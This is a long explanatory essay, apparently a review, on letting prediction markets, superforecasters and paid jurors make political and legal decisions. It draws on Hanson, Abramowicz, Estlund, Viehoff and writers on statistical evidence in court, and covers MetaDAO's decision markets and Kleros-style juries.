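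Both designs divide power between accurate traders and other people. Hanson's traders work towards a goal that politicians have chosen. Abramowicz's traders try to anticipate the opinions of appointed evaluators, so even if they predicted perfectly, a predictocracy would be only as wise as its average evaluator.

### Trial by market

Abramowicz also applies this method to lawsuits. As Allensworth describes the plan, courts would publish the evidence in each dispute and let traders bet on whether a jury would find the defendant liable. A small sample of cases would go to real juries, whose verdicts would settle the bets on those cases, and market prices would decide the other cases.

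The attraction of deciding cases by market price is consistency. Suppose two thirds of juries would side with the tenant in a certain kind of dispute. Today, a third of these tenants lose because of the jury they happen to get. If courts found for the tenant whenever the price was above 50 cents, all of them would win. Allensworth notes that the cut-off and the time for reading the price still have to be determined.

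The price would reflect how juries are likely to vote, not how likely it is that the landlord broke the lease. If every jury thought there was a 60% chance that the landlord broke it, every jury would find for the tenant under the civil standard, and the price would be close to $1. If juries in some city tended to disbelieve tenants, skilled traders would make money by betting against honest tenants. The market could therefore predict verdicts very accurately while repeating the juries' mistakes.

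Allensworth objects that trials exist to find out what happened in one particular case. General knowledge makes it more likely that a person had cereal for breakfast than shepherd's pie, but it doesn't establish what they ate this morning. Requiring a unanimous verdict also lets one juror resist an opinion the others share. Traders could allow for this by betting on how often juries would fail to agree, but no one in a market has a holdout juror's power to stop a particular verdict. Allensworth also thinks markets are least reliable where courts most need help, because the important facts in a dispute are often known to few people or kept secret.

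Cost is another obstacle. *Book review*, a 2008 review of *Predictocracy* on the Bayesian Investor blog, argues that attracting traders to a small claim would probably require subsidies much larger than what the court costs now. Abramowicz offers trial by market as an illustration and says he still prefers traditional government, partly because so much about the alternatives is uncertain. He would start by using normative markets to recommend decisions.

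Hanson criticised the book for going far beyond the evidence. In *Deliberation in Prediction Markets*, he complained that Abramowicz had "never actually seen, much less touched, most of the blocks he describes". Abramowicz pointed to a mathematical paper on one of his designs, the deliberative market, which pays traders according to the price some time after their bet. Traders profit only if others come to share their view, so they have a reason to explain it. Hanson replied that the result also depended on assuming that each trader had one piece of information and could not share it privately. An ordinary market would encourage the same openness under those assumptions.

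Hanson's criticism of the proof seems fair, though he later apologised for his tone. But his complaint about untested designs also applied to futarchy, which his own manifesto calls untried. Prediction markets had been shown to forecast well, but no government had used one to make its laws.

### Manipulation, thin trading and the evaluators

Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, list "incentives to bias" and "thin markets" alongside decision selection bias. Incentives to bias arise because people may care more about a decision than about their trading profits. Abramowicz gives the example of road builders who buy contracts on heavy future traffic so that officials will widen a highway. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) describes a similar problem within companies, where an expert may misreport demand for a product to steer research money to their own division.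 It proposes payments that offset such interests. Designing these payments requires some idea of what each expert stands to gain.

Open manipulation should fail, because other traders can profit by betting against it. Hidden manipulation is harder to correct because when a stranger buys heavily, other traders reasonably suspect that the stranger knows something, so they push the price only part of the way back. Abramowicz accepts this risk because most large trades carry information, and he cites an experiment in which manipulators made prices more accurate by giving better-informed traders more to win. But according to Allensworth, two sustained attempts to manipulate an election market in 2004 caused large price movements that seemed to have no basis in new information.

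Using points instead of money would at least stop a rich company from buying a result. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, says that an experiment he ran more than 20 years ago disproved the idea that accurate markets need real money. He has made a living from prediction markets for 25 years, so he has an interest in their reputation. A lobbyist who cares about a decision would also readily sacrifice points to influence it.

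Markets with few traders are easier to manipulate and may not produce a useful price. Abramowicz found contracts on Imran Khan becoming prime minister of Pakistan whose prices implied a chance anywhere between 10% and 90%. He and Hanson would both use subsidies to attract traders. In a futarchy, however, a subsidy for trading on national welfare might mostly pay people to study the economy in general, when the government needs research on one bill.

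A person can also win a bet by changing the measurement that settles it. Servan-Schreiber mentions manipulated temperature readings among the recent scandals on commercial prediction markets. These markets already need a procedure for making final rulings on disputed outcomes. In a futarchy, bettors could try to manipulate the national welfare figure. Hanson (2007), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, would have independent agencies measure welfare, with enough duplication and monitoring to deter most corruption. He would also let courts strike down certain changes to the definition of welfare.

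Predictocracy depends just as much on its evaluators. Abramowicz argues that bribing one would be difficult, because nobody knows in advance who will judge a case, and a bribe could affect the decision only if traders expected it beforehand. *Book review* objects that many evaluators may already belong to the interest group that wants a particular decision. If the evaluators were former bankers, for example, banks would not need to bribe them.

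Someone must also control which proposals reach the market. A reader of Hanson's comparison of the two systems worried that people would submit obscure proposals to loot the treasury and then bet on them. A committee could block such proposals, but its members would then hold the real power. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* reaches much the same conclusion about markets that govern cryptocurrency projects. It describes proposals that raise the pass price above the fail price without creating matching value for investors. Reviewers can stop these proposals, but dishonest reviewers could approve harmful proposals of their own and block attempts to undo them.

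### Decision markets in use

Google, Microsoft and the CIA have tried internal prediction markets, though Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* notes that such trials were small. The clearest examples of markets with power over decisions come from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which pool money on a blockchain and use software to carry out many of their decisions. MetaDAO, which runs decision markets for itself and other projects, uses the price of a project's token as its measure of welfare. Bankless' *The Beauty of Futarchy* explains that a proposal passes if the token's average price is at least 3% higher in the pass market than in the fail market.

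These markets have made some consequential decisions. According to Bankless, MetaDAO's market once approved destroying some of its tokens against its own team's wishes. Another market shut down mtnCapital, an investment project that had lost momentum, and returned money to the project's token holders.

In June 2026, a market approved a deal to take the ZKFG project private. The deal included payments to token holders, a transfer of intellectual property and permission to wind the project up. Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private as ZKFG-008 Passes* reports $647,450 of trading over three days. The token closed at $0.1614 in the pass market, about 4.5% above its close of $0.1545 in the fail market.

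Adoption started slowly. Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* described limited use of MetaDAO before Sanctum, a financial start-up, became the first project on the Solana blockchain to adopt it fully. Sanctum's first market drew more than 200 trades in three hours. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* counts six token launches on MetaDAO in the last quarter of 2025, up from one in each earlier quarter. The platform also began moving part of each project's trading funds into its decision markets, which should make those markets more liquid. By October 2026, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, an average of about $2.3 million each, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*.

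CoinDesk's *MetaDAO Hires Futarchy's Creator Robin Hanson as Adviser* (2025) reported that MetaDAO hired Hanson as a paid adviser in February 2025. He therefore had a financial interest in the subject when he answered Dynomight later that year, though he concedes the coin examples in his reply and anyone can check his reasoning.

MetaDAO's use of average prices also shows how hard it is to follow Hanson's advice to measure prices over a short, known period. Averaging over several days makes a brief burst of manipulation less effective, but it also means that prices from the first day affect the result even if traders learn something important on the last. A shorter period would reduce this problem, but a manipulator would not have to distort prices for as long.

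Token holders mostly agree that they want a higher price, and they can check that price at any moment. A country has no share price, and its citizens disagree about what counts as success. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that even in DAOs, a few people may decide how to frame a market and which values to build into it. The examples also don't show whether traders chose better than a vote or a manager would have. ZKFG's holders know what they received from the deal, but the fail market's $0.1545 is only an estimate of what their tokens would have been worth without it.

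## The objection that knowing best does not entitle anyone to rule

People who buy a DAO's tokens agree to its rules and can sell the tokens if they dislike the rules. Most citizens never agreed to their government, so a government that handed decisions to accurate forecasters would owe them some other reason to obey. David Estlund, the philosopher who debated Caplan on this point, argues that accuracy alone cannot be that reason.

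### The expert/boss fallacy

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, accepts much of the case for rule by the wise. He thinks political questions have better and worse answers, at least in the modest sense that if sex discrimination is unjust, it is true that it is unjust. He also thinks some people know these answers better than others and might decide more accurately than any democracy. But he denies that knowing best entitles them to rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and calls the mistaken inference the expert/boss fallacy.

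An argument from knowledge to power therefore needs another premise. In a post for Cato Unbound, Estlund considers the obvious one, that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. If that were true, Catholics would have a right to rule everyone else as long as Catholicism was correct, and if they were powerful enough, nobody else would have to agree that it was. Estlund thinks this can't be right, and that the argument is no better with economists in place of Catholics. The same objection applies to superforecasters.

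Caplan's *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) answers that majorities give orders too. Caplan says that economists who stop a majority from imposing a tariff are mostly preventing it from bossing consumers around. He adds that if it is arrogant to boss people because you know better, it is even more arrogant to do it without knowing better. Estlund's reply, *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound), accepts that a majority bosses people as much as a panel of economists would. Estlund thinks that some bosses can justify their authority, but not by saying "because I know best". He therefore has to explain what would justify it.

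### A justification that reasonable people could accept

Estlund assumes that nobody has authority over others without a justification that everyone with a "qualified" point of view could accept. Mad or vicious views do not qualify, so racists cannot block a law on equal rights by objecting to equality. But a view can qualify even if it is mistaken. Suppose the Pope really knows God's will. Atheists who doubt this are wrong, but they are neither mad nor vicious, so the Pope's knowledge cannot justify ruling over them.

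Some critics think that only correct objections should count. Estlund replies that people can also be right or wrong about what a good justification is. The correct view may be that rulers owe a justification even to reasonable people who are mistaken about religion or politics.

Caplan suspected that this requirement was close to a circular defence of democracy. He wrote in Cato Unbound (2006) that many of the public's views won't count as reasonable unless popularity decides what is reasonable. He considered the average American's opinions on economics "at least moderately crazy and vicious".

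In *General Acceptability Doesn’t Presuppose Democracy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund answered that his test depends on what reasonable people could accept, not on how many do. He says the test would justify rule by economists, within limits, if no reasonable person could deny that they had superior political wisdom.

This answers the charge of circularity, but Estlund put off answering Caplan's question about how wrong a majority could be. In his longer works he deliberately leaves the boundary of reasonable views undefined. This gap is serious because experts would pass the test much more often if views that ignore strong evidence counted as unreasonable.

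### Biases that come with knowledge

Estlund still has to show that experts would fail his test, and he regards Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes as the hardest case. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, he grants that a well-educated population will tend to govern itself more wisely, other things being equal. His "demographic objection" is that educated people may also have more of some trait that damages their judgment, so they will not necessarily govern more wisely than everyone together.

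A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose an unprejudiced person with little education makes the right political choice 60% of the time. Education adds 10 percentage points, and a certain prejudice takes away 30. If 20% of uneducated people and 60% of educated people have the prejudice, the uneducated group will be right 54% of the time on average. The educated group will be right only 52% of the time, even though education made each of its members more accurate.

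A government could try to correct for this by giving extra votes only to a sample of educated people with the same mix of race, class and gender as the population. Estlund imagines someone who still doubts the sample. Officials could adjust it for religion too, but they may be unable to measure whether it contains too many racists. Estlund also suggests that educated people might be more sexually frustrated than others and govern like puritans. The doubter may not even have a particular trait in mind.

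Estlund claims only that a reasonable person could suspect such a bias, not that it exists. The history of giving some citizens more power than others provides grounds for suspicion. For example, Southern US states once used literacy tests that kept poor black citizens from voting.

Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that suspecting educated people of unknown biases is enough to reject giving them more votes. Unknown traits can help as well as harm, since educated people might turn out to be less racist than others. The whole electorate may also have unnoticed biases. A country has to give people either equal or unequal votes, so a suspicion that applies equally to both is no reason to reject only one. Estlund partly agrees. He says that comparisons of wisdom cannot justify equal voting either, and that he isn't defending it. Lippert-Rasmussen's reply is convincing against a suspicion without evidence,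 but a critic who can point to a bias that the proposed rulers have and other people lack still has a good objection.

Lippert-Rasmussen also points out that Estlund's requirement doesn't always rule out government by the few. In a country where almost everyone is a Nazi, most people's objections would not qualify, so the few who weren't Nazis could claim power on the grounds that they knew better.

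Even so, Lippert-Rasmussen agrees with Estlund that knowledge doesn't automatically justify power, because who decides can affect which results are possible. Suppose experts design a water-rationing plan that would save 100 million litres if everyone followed it, but residents resent it and it saves only 60 million. If the residents had voted, they would have chosen a plan that could save at most 80 million, and they would have followed it. The town would therefore save more water by letting residents decide.

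### Why a mistaken verdict can still be binding

Estlund still thinks the quality of decisions matters. He argues that if democracy were valuable only because it was fair, a country could replace elections with coin tosses, which give everyone the same zero chance of influencing the result. People object to this because they expect voters to bring at least some intelligence to a decision. In *Knowing and Ruling* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he looks for a way to use that intelligence without making "invidious comparisons" between people who know and people who don't.

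He takes the jury as his model. When a jury convicts someone after a proper trial, the jailer has a duty not to release the prisoner, even if the jury was wrong. When a jury acquits someone, neighbours who still think that person is guilty may not take revenge. A verdict decided by tossing a coin would not create these duties. The jury's verdict binds people partly because evidence, cross-examination and discussion make juries more likely to be right.

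Estlund calls this structure epistemic proceduralism. A decision gets its authority from the procedure that produced it, and the procedure has authority partly because it tends to produce correct decisions. Estlund (2009) adds in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that this tendency must be recognisable from all qualified points of view. A democratically enacted tax can therefore bind someone even if it charges them more than is fair, although Estlund accepts that some laws are too unjust to bind anyone.

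The procedure must do better than chance and better than any other procedure that reasonable people could all accept, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate one. So if juries were right in 80% of cases and a superforecaster would be right in 90%, the juries would keep their authority unless reasonable people could all accept the superforecaster's claim to decide.

Estlund also needs to explain why people have a duty to obey a procedure they never agreed to. He argues that refusing to agree may not free someone from a duty if the refusal is itself wrong. Suppose a friend who has recently given a man a lot of help needs to clear out a garage and asks him to work under her direction. If it would be wrong for him to refuse, Estlund thinks he has a duty to follow her instructions as though he had agreed. Estlund calls this normative consent. He argues that it would also be wrong to refuse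 to accept a decent system of jury trials where people would otherwise have no criminal justice, and he applies similar reasoning to democracy.

This step is open to doubt, because people often have a right to refuse things they ought to accept. Estlund admits that someone who wrongly refuses to lend a car keeps the right to it. He replies that taking the car interferes with the owner's property, whereas authority only creates duties. But courts usually enforce the duties they create.

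To explain why democracy does better than chance, Estlund considers the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. If voters are each slightly more likely than not to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of a large group will be more reliable than any one voter. With 1,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority will be right about 73% of the time, which is less than the "almost certain" Estlund claims. With 10,000 voters the figure is about 98%. But Estlund points out that prejudice can make voters right less than half the time, and then adding more voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. He hopes instead that people will do better by reasoning together, though he offers no measurements of how much this helps.

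In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan objects that doing better than chance is too low a standard for people with power over others. His competence principle is a version of what he calls the "anti-authority tenet", that ignorance or moral unreasonableness justifies withholding power. For the sake of argument, he accepts that a voting exam would fail Estlund's acceptability test, because reasonable people would disagree about where to draw the line. But voting ages fail it too. They exclude some clever 17-year-olds while letting David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, vote. Brennan thinks a good exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, and less unjust than enforcing the decisions of incompetent voters.

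The anti-authority tenet is weaker than the comparison with voting ages. Taking power away from ignorant people leaves others in power over them, and the ignorant can still ask what entitles those others to rule. The voting-age comparison is imperfect, though, because some people might fail the exam all their lives, whereas everyone who lives long enough reaches the voting age.

### Finding an expert worth obeying

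Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* (2016) argues against rule by experts without using Estlund's acceptability requirement. It starts from an idea close to Raz's thesis, that an expert's orders can bind people because obeying makes up for their own mistakes. Obeying does so only if people can identify the expert, and what the expert requires of them, more reliably than they can work out what to do for themselves.

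In the flood-prone valley, the villagers were right 70% of the time and the forecaster 90%. Suppose an impostor who is right 40% of the time also gives orders, and the villagers cannot tell the two apart. If they choose one at random, they will be right only 65% of the time, so they would do better to trust their own judgment. They gain from obeying only if they can pick the real forecaster more than 60% of the time.

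Political authority also requires that most people have reason to obey the same expert, because a government makes rules for everyone. Viehoff thinks this is often possible for practical skills. People who can't make shoes can tell whether a pair fits, and people with different ideas about medicine can see whose patients recover. But to check someone's record of moral judgments, people have to rely on their own moral views. A religious conservative and a secular socialist will probably find different people wise, so although each may have good reason to follow someone, no one will have authority over both.

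People could all obey the same expert without recognising the expertise. Children, for example, obey their parents simply because they are their parents, and often benefit from the parents' better judgment. Viehoff thinks a custom of obeying everyone with a certain title would soon fail in politics, because power would attract people who acquired the title without the expertise. Citizens who didn't know why they were obeying also couldn't tell when they should stop.

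Viehoff acknowledges that his argument depends on how much people actually disagree. It also doesn't rule out narrower kinds of authority. If someone has a heart attack on a plane, a doctor on board might be unable to perform the treatment but able to tell another passenger how to do it. That passenger already has a duty to help and should do what the doctor says. The doctor doesn't need moral expertise, because the passengers aren't asking whether the patient's life is worth saving. Governments, by contrast, usually claim to have weighed all the relevant considerations and decided what people must do.

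### What a public forecasting record changes

A forecasting record makes experts much easier to identify, because novices can readily check it. Two people who disagree about the morality of a war can still agree about who predicted when it would end. They also know why the forecaster has a good reputation, so they can stop listening if the scores get worse.

However, the members of a group chosen for its record may disagree, as the superforecasters did about the origin of Covid-19. To let such a group decide their bet, Wilf and Miller would have needed to agree on how to combine the forecasts before seeing them. Combining judgments can also improve them. Estlund, following Aristotle, notes that the best student in a class would do worse on a test than the top few students working together.

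Scores also address much of Estlund's worry about hidden biases. Education is only one influence on a person's judgment, and other influences can cancel it out. A score reflects all of them, including those nobody has thought of. In the made-up example, researchers who scored people's choices would find that the educated group was right 52% of the time and the uneducated group 54%, even if the researchers had never heard of the prejudice. The demographic objection therefore largely fails for the kinds of questions in the record.

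The objection is much stronger when forecasters move on to questions of another kind. Ingham and Wiens argue in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* that choosing people for their observed competence can introduce bias, because whatever made them competent may also make them worse in other ways. Suppose the best forecasters tend to be people with plenty of free time to follow the news. They might be richer than average, or less likely to have children. Their accuracy on questions about foreign elections would not show whether this affected their judgment of a tenant's excuse for late rent or a mother's evidence in a custody case.

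Brennan says that better evidence makes a voting exam less objectionable, and that no reasonable person could object to the exam if the evidence were indisputable. This also suggests how a forecasting record might pass Estlund's acceptability test. A record of several thousand forecasts might be nearly indisputable evidence that someone is good at predicting elections. But justifying letting that person decide a lawsuit would also require showing that the skill carries over to lawsuits and that accuracy matters more than anything else the parties could want from a judge, and a reasonable litigant could doubt both.

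Estlund's idea of normative consent, on which people can be bound by an authority they would be wrong to refuse, doesn't give superforecasters authority either. Someone who refuses to accept any court, in order to keep stolen goods, is probably acting wrongly, but it isn't wrong to prefer an ordinary judge to a superforecaster, at least while competent judges are available. Actual consent would be enough, as it was for the judges of the Covid bet. The authority would then come from the agreement, even though the superforecaster's record could be a good reason to agree.

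A forecasting record helps least when people disagree about values. Suppose the valley forecaster gives a 5% chance of a flood tonight, and every villager believes it. Evacuating would be unnecessary 95% of the time, so it makes sense only if staying through a flood is more than 19 times as bad as leaving for no reason. A villager with no animals thinks it is 50 times as bad and wants to leave, while a farmer who would have to abandon a herd thinks it is 10 times as bad and wants to stay. Both would want to leave if the chance were 50%, but no record of past forecasts can show which of them has weighed the losses correctly.

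The villagers could settle that question themselves, perhaps by voting to evacuate whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%, and give the forecaster authority over the estimate. Viehoff accepts that something similar could happen in politics. If citizens have voted for a duty to limit the spread of a disease, and obeying the government's chief scientist is the best way to fulfil it, the scientist's instructions may be binding. The philosopher Anne Jeffrey defends a broader version called limited epistocracy, in which expert institutions have power over non-political subjects that become politically important. These institutions would keep citizens involved by issuing only directives that leave people several workable options. In the valley, for example, officials might order everyone to be out of danger by nightfall but let them choose between leaving and moving to higher ground.

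A government could also appoint good forecasters to positions that already have authority. Viehoff points out that people who live under a court can benefit from an accurate judge even if they cannot tell that the judge is accurate. But the authority belongs to the position. If a minister mistakenly appoints the weaker of two candidates, only the weaker candidate's rulings are binding. The better candidate has no right to the job either, since a government could recognise expertise with a prize instead. Viehoff also warns that the abilities an office requires can change. A minister choosing an arbitrator for the next two years can reasonably give recent forecasting scores a lot of weight, but writing a minimum score into a constitution would be riskier.

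## The objection that judging is not predicting

Suppose a government appoints an outstanding forecaster as an arbitrator, and both sides in a dispute accept the appointment. The losing side can't then complain that the arbitrator lacked authority, but it can still complain that the arbitrator only worked out what probably happened, when a judge should have done more. If that complaint is right, even a perfectly accurate probability isn't enough to decide the case.

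### How sure a court should be

A court that learns there is an 85% chance that a clerk forged a signature still has to decide whether 85% is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets out a common way to decide, which is to compare the expected costs of the two possible mistakes. Let C1 be the cost of wrongly finding against the clerk, C2 the cost of wrongly finding for the clerk, and p the probability that the clerk did it. Finding against the clerk has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and finding for the clerk has an expected cost of p × C2. The court should find against the clerk only if the first figure is lower, which is the case when

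p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If the clerk's employer sues for money and the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so a probability of 85% is enough for the employer to win. If a prosecutor charges the clerk with a crime, and convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, so the same probability is too low to convict.

A high threshold for conviction makes a court less accurate. Suppose 100 defendants each have an 85% chance of being guilty. Convicting them all would produce about 15 wrong verdicts, and acquitting them all about 85, so a court that wanted only to be right as often as possible would convict everyone. But if a wrongful conviction is 10 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, 15 wrongful convictions are as bad as 150 wrongful acquittals. Acquitting everyone is then better, even though most of the verdicts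 would be wrong.

Someone has to choose the ratio of the harm of a wrongful conviction to that of a wrongful acquittal. In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) tries to derive such ratios from the punishments in a country's laws. He assumes that a wrongful conviction is worse when the undeserved punishment is more severe, while the harm of a wrongful acquittal stays the same. If every three years in prison add one unit of severity, a 30-year sentence for murder gives a ratio of 10 and a conviction threshold of 91%. The maximum Dutch penalty for shoplifting, four years and a fine, gives a ratio of about 1.35 and a threshold of 57%.

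Günther offers these figures only as a proof of concept, and the second is hard to accept. If every accused shoplifter had a 58% chance of being guilty, a court using his threshold would convict them all, and 42 in every 100 would be innocent. Other scholars would also count the benefits of correct verdicts, such as preventing a murderer from committing more crimes. Günther leaves these out because he thinks a judge should aim only to give people what they deserve. So people who agree about the probability of guilt and how bad each mistake is may still disagree about which consequences a judge should consider.

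A forecaster's defenders can answer that a legislature could set the threshold and leave only the estimate to the forecaster, as the villagers could in the flood-prone valley. This is a good answer, and it resembles the current practice of a judge telling a jury which standard of proof to use. But a small error near the threshold can then change the verdict. A forecaster who says 93% when the evidence supports only 89% adds just 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, but turns an acquittal into a conviction if the threshold lies between the two.

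### What a judge may assume at the start

Dividing the work this way is harder in criminal cases, because courts also restrict how a judge may arrive at the probability. A forecaster would normally start with how often similar claims turn out to be true. If 80% of people charged with forgery are guilty, a forecaster who knows nothing else about the clerk should put the probability of guilt at 80%, but a court that presumes the clerk innocent can't start from that figure.

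Günther proposes that a judge start with a probability of guilt equal to one minus the threshold. With a threshold of 10/11, the starting probability is 1/11, or odds of 1 to 10. To raise those odds above 10 to 1, the evidence must be more than 100 times as likely if the clerk is guilty as if the clerk is innocent. The forecaster, who starts at odds of 4 to 1, would reach the same threshold with evidence only 2.5 times as likely.

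Suppose the evidence is in fact 20 times as likely if the clerk is guilty as if the clerk is innocent. The forecaster's odds rise to 80 to 1, a probability of about 99%, while the judge's rise to only 2 to 1, or 67%. The forecaster's probabilities would score better over many cases, yet on Günther's account the judge is right to acquit. A court could tell the forecaster to start from 1/11 and estimate only the strength of the evidence. But tournaments score final probabilities, so a good record would be less direct evidence of skill at judging the strength of evidence.

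Günther's starting probability is only one proposal. Others would base it on facts such as how many people could have committed the crime. Günther objects that judges could then choose different comparison groups and reach different verdicts. In one of his examples, raising the starting probability from 12% to 13% raises the final probability from 84% to 91%, enough to change the verdict when the threshold is 90%.

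### The spectators who may have paid

Judges disagree about how far to rely on probabilities. In *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding* (2019), Hunt and Mostyn, the latter a judge, defend the use of probability in two English family cases against criticism from the Court of Appeal. They argue that the laws of probability help fact-finders avoid contradicting themselves, though they don't think such reasoning is always necessary or enough.

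Some of the distrust comes from bad statistics. At the English trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died, a paediatrician testified that the chance of two such natural deaths in one family was 1 in 73 million. Dawid (2008) quotes the judge telling the jury that "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics", although they could give the figure some weight. The jury convicted Clark, but an appeal court later overturned the verdict. The paediatrician had squared the chance of one death, which wrongly treated deaths in the same family as unrelated. A low chance of two natural deaths also proves little unless it is compared with the chance of a mother killing two babies, which is low as well. A competent forecaster would probably have noticed both mistakes.

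The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) describes a case in which nobody makes a mistake with the statistics. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say whether a certain spectator paid or climbed over the fence. The chance that he didn't pay is 50.1%, just above the civil standard of proof. Cohen thinks it would be "manifestly unjust" to make him pay on that basis. If the organisers could win against him, they could win against every other spectator too, and collect 1,000 admission fees despite conceding that 499 people had already paid.

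A forecaster who gave 50.1% for every spectator would be perfectly calibrated, and nobody with the same information could expect a better score. Making everyone pay would also lead to 499 mistakes, compared with 501 for letting everyone off. If Cohen is right, a court can have the best possible forecast and apply the correct threshold, and still have no good reason to find against the spectator.

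Cohen blames the assumption that the two sides' chances must add up to 100%, so that a weak case for one side means a strong case for the other. He would compare how much each side has done to prove its case, which allows both cases to be weak. He quotes a Massachusetts judge who said in 1940 that a court couldn't conclude that a new car was coloured merely because coloured cars outnumbered black ones. The judge required "actual belief", based on the evidence, that the claim was true.

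The problem remains when the odds are more extreme. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes a stadium where only ten of 1,000 spectators bought tickets, so a randomly chosen spectator has a 99% chance of being a gatecrasher. It also compares two lawsuits over a bus accident. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the local buses. The chance of a mistake is the same in both lawsuits, but courts usually accept the witness's evidence as proof and reject the market share.

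### Evidence that depends on what the defendant did

Enoch and his co-authors first look for the difference outside the law. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets doesn't know from the odds alone that it has lost, but does know after reading the winning numbers in a newspaper, even if the chance of a misprint makes error just as likely. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed different numbers and the holder would have believed something else, whereas the odds would have been the same.

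Enoch and colleagues call a belief sensitive when the person probably would not have held it if it had been false. A court's finding based on the witness is sensitive, because the witness would probably have said so if the bus had belonged to another company. A finding based on market share is not, because Blue Bus would own 70% of the buses whichever bus caused the accident.

But Enoch, Fisher and Spectre don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a legal system for their children to live under. One system convicts only when its courts know that the accused is guilty. The other makes no such demand but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. They later complained, in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, that several philosophers had misread them on this point.

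They themselves distrust bare statistics because such evidence weakens the incentive to obey the law. Suppose admission to the stadium costs $20, and a court orders every spectator to pay because most people climbed the fence. Someone who had bought a ticket would pay $40, while a gatecrasher would pay only $20, so anyone who expected such a ruling would be foolish to buy a ticket. Video evidence strengthens the incentive to obey, because what a camera records depends on what each person does.

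This explanation fits the stadium case well because one person's choice hardly changes the statistics. Enoch and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker elsewhere. A bus company may respond to a threat of liability by training its drivers better, and a would-be murderer who decides not to kill may leave no crime to investigate. Enoch and colleagues see no practical reason to reject relying on statistics if doing so wouldn't damage incentives, or if other benefits outweighed the damage. They also think DNA matches are usually sensitive, since an innocent person's DNA would probably not have matched. Some American appeal courts have upheld convictions that rested almost entirely on such matches.

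The argument does show a risk in judging by forecast, because Brier scores don't reflect how a forecaster reached a probability. If courts relied on forecasts based on a defendant's neighbourhood and age, people in some neighbourhoods would have less to gain from obeying the law, however accurate the forecasts were. A court could forbid its forecasters to use such information, but they would then have less information than they had when they earned their records.

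### When refusing statistics is unjust

Krauss argues in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* that statistics alone should be enough in both civil and criminal trials. He accepts that such evidence may not give a jury knowledge, but doubts that defendants care. An innocent defendant wants a low chance of conviction, and victims want courts to identify the right person. Enoch's group largely agrees with him on this. But Krauss sets aside most practical objections, including the one about incentives, which is the group's main reason for caution.

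A more persuasive argument concerns people who could never win in court without statistics. In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, Ross describes workers who developed mesothelioma, a painful and often fatal disease, after several employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos. The medical theory at the time was that a single fibre could cause the disease, and nobody could tell which employer's asbestos the fibre had come from. To win, workers normally had to prove that they would not have become ill without a particular employer's negligence. None of them could, so their claims were bound to fail until British courts made a series of exceptions, starting with *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*.

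Ross concludes that refusing to rely on statistics can itself be an injustice, because it leaves an injured person without compensation. Relying on statistics also improves the incentives in this case, because if no employer ever has to pay, none has a financial reason to buy face masks.

The asbestos cases are also awkward for a simple threshold. Suppose a worker spent equal periods with three careless employers, and each had a one-in-three chance of causing the disease. A perfect forecaster would say 33% for each, and a court with a 50% threshold would dismiss all three claims, although one employer was certainly responsible. To compensate the worker, the court has to change what the worker must prove, perhaps by making each employer pay for the risk it created. A more accurate forecast of who caused the disease wouldn't settle whether the court should do that.

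### Rewarding jurors for matching the majority

The forecasters discussed so far were trying to find out what happened, but some online systems pay people to predict each other's votes. Kleros, a blockchain platform for settling disputes, selects jurors from volunteers who deposit its tokens, and a larger deposit gives them a better chance of selection. The jurors review the evidence and vote. Those in the majority receive a reward, and those in the minority lose part of their deposit. UMA, which rules on disputed Polymarket bets, also rewards token holders for voting with the majority and gives more votes to those with more tokens.

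Suppose a Kleros juror would gain ten tokens by voting with the majority and lose ten by voting against it. The juror is 90% sure that a seller is in the right, but thinks there is a 70% chance that most jurors will side with the buyer. Voting for the seller has an expected result of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 tokens and voting for the buyer +4, and the juror's 90% confidence in the seller isn't used in calculating either figure.

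Both platforms claim that the reward encourages honest voting. They rely on an idea from the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate when they can't communicate. Two people who will win $1,000 if they meet somewhere in New York tomorrow might both go to Times Square at noon, because each expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such an obvious choice a focal point. If jurors expect each other to vote for the correct answer, that answer becomes the focal point, and voting for it pays best.

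In *Guessing Is Not Judging* (2026), the Oxford legal scholars Horst Eidenmüller and Anna-Sophie Hochgürtel argue that this will often fail. If the right answer were obvious, the two sides would usually have settled to save the cost of a dispute. Jurors could look for the fairest result instead, but the parties may disagree about what is fair. A focal point can also be wrong. If jurors expect each other to distrust foreign sellers, each will do better by voting against a foreign seller, even if none of them shares the prejudice. Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel call this a phony focal point.

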